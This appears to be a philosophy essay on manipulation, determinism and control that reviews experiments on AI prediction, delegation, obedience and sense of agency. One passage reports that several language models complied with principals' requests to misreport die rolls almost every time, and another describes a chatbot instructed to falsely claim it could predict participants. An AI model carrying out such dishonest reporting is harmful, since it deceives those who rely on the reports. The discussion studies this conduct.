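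In *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, Torek builds on Ismael's work to argue that manipulation fixes a person's path in a way that determinism doesn't. He says something limits what we can do only if it would be there whatever we did. The past as we normally describe it, in terms of events like wars and breakfasts, would have been there anyway. But it doesn't settle what Bernie will do, because tiny differences can grow into large ones, as they do in the weather. We would need to describe every particle to settle that.

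At that level, however, the leading deterministic theories in physics imply what happened before a given time as well as what happens after it, given the exact state of the universe at that time. Only the exact past settles what Bernie does, and if he had acted differently, that past would have been different too, including the exact positions of particles thirty years ago.

Torek compares this with the future. Alice leaves for work at eight, and the breeze she makes affects which snowflake blows off an Antarctic ice shelf two weeks later. Given the laws of nature, the exact state of the world on that day implies when she left home. She can't control snowflakes, but nobody would conclude from this that she can't control when she leaves for work.

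Diana is different, because Mele imagines her outside the system she controls. Suppose Diana has planned for Ernie to steal a wallet, and his sister is about to ring with exciting news. Bernie would take such a call, become distracted and miss the wallet. Diana would have foreseen the call and arranged for Ernie to switch off his phone. If one motive were not enough to make him steal, she would have given him another.

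Critics can object that Bernie still couldn't have left the wallet alone given exactly the same past. Torek's argument doesn't show that he could, and whether he needs that ability is the old dispute about Ruth and her telephone. But Torek has found a real difference between Ernie and Bernie, which is also the difference between Petrov's two cooks. Diana and the second cook would have adjusted their plans if the person had been different, while the laws of physics and the Monday cook don't adjust to the person.

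Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that Diana could not exist in a universe with physical laws like ours, because the speed of light limits her like any other predictor inside the world. They imagine someone toppling a long line of dominoes to light up a sign at the moment radiation that will disable the switch leaves the sun.

This is a good reply to arguments that need a perfect manipulator, but most steering doesn't need one. De Marco and Cyr point out that people still judge a victim not responsible even when there is a small chance that the victim will faint before deciding. The doctor who speaks to his patient's sister can also steer the patient even if his plan sometimes fails.

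Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that direct manipulation prevents a person like Plum from acting intentionally at all, because the causes of what happens run through another agent in the wrong way. Plum would then be like Davidson's climber, whose hand loosened without his loosening it. Pereboom's argument would fail at its first step, since people in an ordinary deterministic universe do act and Plum would not.

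This conclusion is easier to accept if the scientists control Plum's every thought than if they press the button once. After a single press, Plum still works out what to do and does it, however selfish his reasoning has become. The woman in the shoe shop is even less like the climber, because she buys the shoes herself, although the assistant chose which pair she would try on last.

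## What experiments show about delegating and being predicted

Unlike thought experiments, which can stipulate how people react, experiments show what people do when they believe that somebody has predicted their choice, hand a task to a proxy, or act on orders. They usually involve students or online volunteers and a few dollars. Their results can't settle what should count as control.

### A predictor that predicted nothing

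Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a version of Newcomb's problem in four online studies with 1,305 participants. Box A always contained $1, and box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only box B. They read that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that box B held the $3 only if the system had predicted they would take only box B. The researchers did not tell them the prediction or the system's accuracy. A comparison group had the same choice, but a random wheel had determined what was in box B.

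In the first study, 41 of the 100 people in the AI group gave up the sure dollar, compared with 26 of the 100 in the wheel group. In the second, with 601 participants, the figures were 45 and 15 per cent. Some people in that study first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot. It asked about things like their last expensive purchase, and the researchers had instructed it to finish by claiming to know what they would do next. Of these people, 42 per cent gave up the dollar, so the chat made no difference.

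The system had not actually predicted anything. In the first study, for instance, box B contained $3 for everyone in the AI group, so those who took only box B got $3 when they could have had $4 by taking both. Even if people control whatever repeats their reasoning, as one view holds, these participants had no control over what was in box B, because nothing had repeated theirs. They directly controlled which boxes they took, but believing in the prediction changed which ones some of them chose.

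Naito and Shirado calculate that leaving the dollar cut earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent. About 43 per cent of the people in the AI groups left the dollar, so the average loss across those groups was 43 cents a person. That is 10.7 per cent of the $4 available if box B is always full, and 42.9 per cent of the $1 available if it is always empty. These figures compare the AI groups with people who always take both boxes, but about 18 per cent of the people in the random groups also left the dollar, so the supposed prediction accounts for only about 25 of the 43 cents.

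The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In the third study, 303 people read about imaginary situations. In one, a phone company has already decided which customers will get a cheap plan, based on a prediction of how much data each will use. A customer is then offered a free data coupon that will soon expire and must decide whether to take it. Across this and two other situations, people turned down the extra benefit 10.6 per cent of the time when the story included no prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 per cent when a human expert had.

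No money depended on these answers, and some participants may not have accepted the story as written. One refused a second job interview so as not to "jeopardize" an offer from the first company, although the story said that company had already decided.

### Why people left the dollar

Naito and Shirado don't think that leaving the dollar is necessarily irrational. It can make sense for people who treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, as evidential decision theorists do. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right. Box B alone is then worth 3*p* dollars on average, and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Taking only box B is better when

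3*p* > 4 − 3*p*, or *p* > 2/3.

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor only has to be right slightly more than half the time. The required accuracy is higher here because the sure sum is a third of the larger prize instead of a thousandth.

In the second study, participants estimated the AI's accuracy after choosing but before learning what was in the box. On average, they thought it would match their choice 62 or 63 times in 100, which is not quite enough. Some must have given higher figures, but people who left the dollar didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took it.

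Naito and Shirado suggest that people's choices also depend on whether they believe they can act against their inclinations. Someone who believes she can will take both boxes, even if she thinks the AI has worked out what she is inclined to do. Someone who expects to act on her inclination will see her choice as a sign of what is in box B. This idea is reasonable, but the researchers didn't ask people about this belief. They estimated its strength for each group from the choices people made, and the resulting model fitted only slightly better than one in which everybody reasoned from evidence.

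Participants' comments suggest other reasons for leaving the dollar as well. Several said they had guessed that the AI would expect them to play safe, so they did the opposite. This was a bad plan, because if the AI had expected them to take both boxes, box B would have been empty and they would have received no bonus. They were trying to defy the prediction, not treating their choice as evidence that it matched. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to leave the dollar, whereas beliefs about free will and determinism made no difference. Evidential reasoning probably explains why some participants left the dollar, but not why all of them did.

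In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always "predicted" box B alone for half of them and both boxes for the other half. In the group where it always "predicted" both boxes, fewer people left the dollar as the rounds went on, but 30.6 per cent still did so in the last round, twice the rate among people who had played once with a random generator in the second study.

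The paper says this effect survived five failed predictions in a row. But people had seen only four results when they made their fifth choice, and the prediction had failed only in rounds where they took box B alone. For anyone who took both boxes every time, all of the AI's predictions had been correct.

As people switched to taking both boxes, the AI's fixed guesses came true more often. Across both halves, its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, which Naito and Shirado compare to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that someone who opens box B and finds it empty has a good reason to take the dollar next time, whatever she thinks of the AI. A group that played five rounds with an empty box and no predictor would have shown whether the prediction had any effect of its own.

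### A duel with a computer

Other experimenters have tried to predict people's actions from signs that preceded them. Schultze-Kraft (2016), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, describes an experiment that used the readiness potential to study how late people can cancel a movement. The readiness potential is a slow electrical change in the brain that starts more than a second before a spontaneous movement. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet found that it begins several hundred milliseconds before people say they decided to move, and philosophers and scientists have argued ever since about what this means for free will.

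Each participant sat with a foot near a pedal and watched a light. Starting two seconds after it turned green, they could press the pedal whenever they liked, but they had to stay still if the light turned red. They won a round by pressing before the light turned red. In the first stage the light turned red at random times, and a computer used recordings of each person's brain activity to learn what it looked like before a press. In the second stage the computer turned the light red whenever it detected that pattern, though the participants didn't know this. Before the third stage the experimenters told them that the computer was trying to predict them, and asked them to be unpredictable. Twelve people took part, but two had signals too weak for the computer to use.

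| How the round ended | Random red light | Computer predicts, participants don't know | Computer predicts, participants know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed after it turned red | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move but stopped in time | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Red light and no movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

The participants won no more often in the third stage, when they knew about the computer, than in the second, and their readiness potentials kept the same shape. Schultze-Kraft notes that they made only about a hundred movements each in the third stage, and might have learned to evade the computer with more practice.

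More usefully, the red light also showed people that the computer had predicted they would move at that moment. Whether they could then stop themselves depended on when the light came. Sensors on the calf recorded when the muscle became active. If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle would have become active, people hardly ever moved. If it came later, they began to move but could often stop before the pedal was down. Schultze-Kraft calls this limit a point of no return. It seems to be mostly the time people need to notice a signal and stop, since a command takes only about 25 to 30 milliseconds to travel from the brain to the calf.

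In rounds with a red light and no movement, either the participant cancelled a movement or the computer raised a false alarm. To tell which, the researchers looked for a second brain signal that accompanies preparation for movement. A program trained on this signal classified such rounds correctly 58.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With the random red lights of the first stage, it did no better than chance. So people probably did cancel some movements early, but nobody knows how many.

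The computer monitored people's brain activity for a sign like the twitch on Jones's face in Frankfurt's example. Frankfurt's critics said that such a sign doesn't guarantee the decision that usually follows it, and this experiment supports them. People whose brains already showed the sign could still keep their feet still when the light gave them a reason to, unless it came in the last fifth of a second before they moved. The experiment tested control over whether and when to press a pedal. As Schultze-Kraft points out, it didn't test choices between different actions.

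The experiment also doesn't show that the computer discovered people's decisions before they did. *Probing for intentions* reports a later experiment in which researchers interrupted participants and asked whether they were aware of preparing to move. The build-up of the readiness potential before the interruptions was unrelated to their answers, which suggests that the potential doesn't mark the start of a conscious intention.

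*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by the group behind the pedal experiment, notes that a machine could press the pedal faster than a person by acting as soon as it detected the signal. But the point of no return varies from one movement to the next, and it may be impossible to tell in a given case whether it has passed. The review therefore advises against triggering any critical action this way, because people would lose the chance to think again. Even if its prediction were accurate, a machine acting as a person's proxy in this way would remove their last chance to stop.

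### Leaving the lie to a machine

People who delegate a task also choose how precisely to say what they want. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether that choice affects how much people cheat. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves and the others gave the job to a simple computer program.

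| Who reported the rolls | What a participant had to do to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report a false number | about 95% |
| A program following rules | Write a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" | about 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Pick a set of examples with false reports | about 50% |
| A program given a goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | about 15% |

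The last figure may exaggerate the dishonesty, because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest. Somebody who turned it by one notch counted as a cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of program they were offered, and they cheated at similar rates.

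Someone who turns the dial to profit never has to decide on a particular lie. She gives up direct control over each number but keeps indirect control over the total, because the program adjusts the reports to suit the setting she chose. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more this way because it does less damage to their self-image. This is plausible, though the results of their questions about participants' moral feelings were unclear. Self-image also doesn't fully explain the second row of the table. Writing a rule that turns ones into sixes is as explicit as lying, yet fewer people were honest when they wrote rules than when they reported the rolls themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps people find it easier to cheat when something else makes the report, even if they have told it exactly what to say.

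In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, some for a human agent and some for an AI model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. Many of the human agents reported the true rolls instead, although they would have earned more by obeying. In this study and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating.

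These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The most effective way to stop them from cheating was to end the participant's instructions with an added sentence that explicitly forbade misreporting the rolls.

A dishonest principal therefore had more control over the machines than over the people. Both kinds of agent nearly always did as they were told when the principal wanted honest reports. When the principal wanted false ones, a human agent might refuse, and the principal then didn't get the outcome they wanted. An agent who may refuse on moral grounds gives the principal less indirect control, which was good in this case.

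### Who gets the blame

People may also delegate so that others will blame them less. The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012) with groups of four. The first player could give everyone five points, or give nine each to himself and the second player and one each to the other two. He could also let the second player choose between these splits. Afterwards, one of the two players who had no say in the split could pay to take points away from the others.

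When the first player chose the unfair split himself, the punishers took points from him. When he left the choice to the second player, who then chose the unfair split, they punished mostly the second player. Yet the first player could have guaranteed a fair split by choosing it, and he knew that the second player stood to gain from the unfair one. The punishers seem to have reasoned as Hart and Honoré thought people do, treating the second player's free choice as the one that mattered. This is evidence about whom people hold responsible, but it doesn't show that the first player had little influence or deserved such light punishment.

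Choosing the right proxy can have a similar effect. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose agents to share out money for them. They tended to choose the agents who gave away the least, and the recipients ended up with less. When Köbis and colleagues showed participants how agents had reported die rolls in the past, participants preferred the dishonest agents, whether human or machine. In both experiments, people could avoid lying or being stingy themselves while knowing roughly what result to expect.

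Delegation can also make people less selfish. As its title indicates, the paper that recounts the Hamman experiment found this effect in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough. People also don't always hold delegation against those who use it. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compared how participants treated someone who had chosen to let a language model decide with how they treated someone who had been randomly assigned to have the model decide. On an index of generous and cooperative behaviour, participants scored 0.53 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

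### Acting on someone else's orders

The second player in Bartling and Fischbacher's game could have chosen the fair split, but people who follow orders often say they had no choice. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) asked whether people following orders also feel less as if they are the ones acting.

The participants were women students, tested in pairs of strangers. One student had two keys. In some pairs, the first key took five pence from the other student and gave it to her. In the rest, it earned her five pence and gave the other student a painful electric shock. The second key did no harm and earned nothing. For part of the session, she chose freely while the experimenter looked away. For another part, the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press each time. The students later swapped roles, so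 both knew what it was like to lose the money or receive the shocks.

Each key press caused a tone 0.2 to 0.8 seconds later, and the student estimated the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when someone else pushes their finger down. Many psychologists call this effect intentional binding and use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. The measure appeals to them because people who have obeyed a cruel order have an obvious motive to say they didn't feel in control, but no obvious motive to misjudge the delay before a tone.

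In the first experiment, the average estimate was 370 milliseconds when students chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. In the second, with 20 students, the averages were 366 and 424.5. In both, the estimates under orders were close to those the students gave when the experimenter used the student's finger to press the key. Orders had the same effect whether or not a particular press did any harm, so the students weren't just distancing themselves from the shocks.

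Participants in the second experiment also rated how responsible they had felt. Their ratings averaged 87 per cent for free choices, 35 per cent under orders, and 18 per cent when the experimenter moved their finger. Orders made them feel much less responsible, but still about twice as responsible as when the experimenter moved their finger.

The samples were small. In the first experiment, the free choices always came before the orders, so practice or boredom may have affected the results. The experimenter also watched closely only when giving orders. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time* reports a later experiment in which the victim was always the same person and participants never swapped roles. Those participants also gave longer estimates when they had no choice.

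Caspar and colleagues don't think their results excuse anyone who obeys an evil order, since society can expect people to resist such orders regardless of how they feel. The results also don't show that the students were wrong about their control. The students moved their own fingers, but the experimenter decided which key to press, so if the feeling of control reflects who decides the outcome, a weaker feeling was accurate.

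Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had one volunteer order another to give shocks to a third. As before, the volunteers who obeyed showed a weaker sense of agency on the timing measure than when they chose for themselves. The commanders also showed a weaker sense of agency than when they gave the shocks themselves. On this measure, the commanders didn't gain the sense of agency that the others lost, although they had decided everything. This fits the idea that the basic feeling of agency comes from the control of movement.

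### What the delay measures

All this assumes that shorter estimates are a sign of a stronger sense of agency, which many researchers now doubt.

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original version of the test. Participants watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and say where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. When the press causes the tone, people place the press later and the tone earlier than they do when each happens alone. The usual explanation is that the brain links the tone to the intention to act. But people may judge any two events to be closer together in time if they think one caused the other, whether or not anyone intended to act.

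In 2019, Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to test whether intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived delay between an action and its outcome, depends on intention. Participants saw and heard events with the same timing and position whether or not they acted. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* reports that the effect was just as large when nobody had acted intentionally. According to *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, it also occurs when people only watch someone else act. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) argues that earlier studies seemed to show an effect of intention because their conditions also differed in other ways that can shorten the perceived delay.

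The question is still open. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* also criticizes the measure but acknowledges that some studies have found a rather small effect of intention. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, a later study by Caspar's group, uses the more neutral term "temporal binding" and describes it as linked to the sense of agency.

Even if the critics are right, the experiments on obedience show that orders change how long people think a delay lasted. Orders might do this by drawing attention to the experimenter, or by making the key press seem less like the cause of the tone. The ratings of responsibility don't depend on the timing measure, but students who had just shocked someone had a motive to play down their part. The timing measure was meant to avoid that problem.

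### Defending a choice one didn't make

People can also feel that an outcome was their choice when it wasn't. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked them to explain their choice. But for three of the fifteen pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

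The participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

On the swapped trials, these people had no control over which photograph they received. They got the one they hadn't chosen, yet they treated it as the result of their decision. Memory may partly explain their mistake, because it is easy to mix up two strangers' faces after a few seconds. Almost everyone would notice a swap between their own house and somebody else's. But many of the choices that people leave to proxies, such as which of two similar shares to buy, involve options that are easy to confuse, as the faces were.

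The figures also show how little it proves when someone accepts an outcome as her own. Suppose a participant takes a photograph and begins to explain why she chose it. Before she spoke, the chance that it was really the one she picked was 12 in 15, or 80 per cent. If people always accept the right photograph, and accept the wrong one 74 per cent of the time, the chance is now

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.74) ≈ 0.84.

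Her confident explanation raised it by only four percentage points. But if she had objected, we could be almost certain that the experimenter had swapped the photographs.

### Is feeling in control evidence of control?

For simple movements, the feeling of control is usually accurate. People who feel that they have just switched on a light have nearly always done so, and fooling them takes a laboratory experiment or a conjuring trick. The feeling is a much poorer guide to whether something else influenced the decision. In Naito and Shirado's AI groups, about 43 people in 100 left the dollar, and about 18 in 100 would have done so with a random wheel. Each of the 43 made her own decision and probably felt that she did, but she couldn't tell from that feeling whether she would also have left the dollar with the wheel. The researchers could detect the influence only by comparing groups.

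People can also sense a connection where there isn't one. In the first stage of the pedal experiment, four of the ten participants said they had waited until they felt that an interruption was coming, although the red light came at random. In the third stage, the computer did predict the participants, and nine of the ten said afterwards that they felt it had been doing so, but the experimenters had told them about the prediction before the stage began.

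People who act through a proxy are likely not to feel in control even when they are. The commanders in Caspar's experiment decided when another person would get a shock, but the timing measure suggested that they felt less agency than when they pressed the key themselves. The woman whose agent sold her house while she slept had no feeling of control over the sale as it happened, whether or not he was following her wishes.

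A better way to test whether a person controls an outcome is to change what they want or ask for and see whether the outcome changes too. A participant who turned Köbis and colleagues' dial to profit might have felt that the program was responsible for the false reports of die rolls. But if she had turned it back to accuracy, the program would have reported the true rolls.
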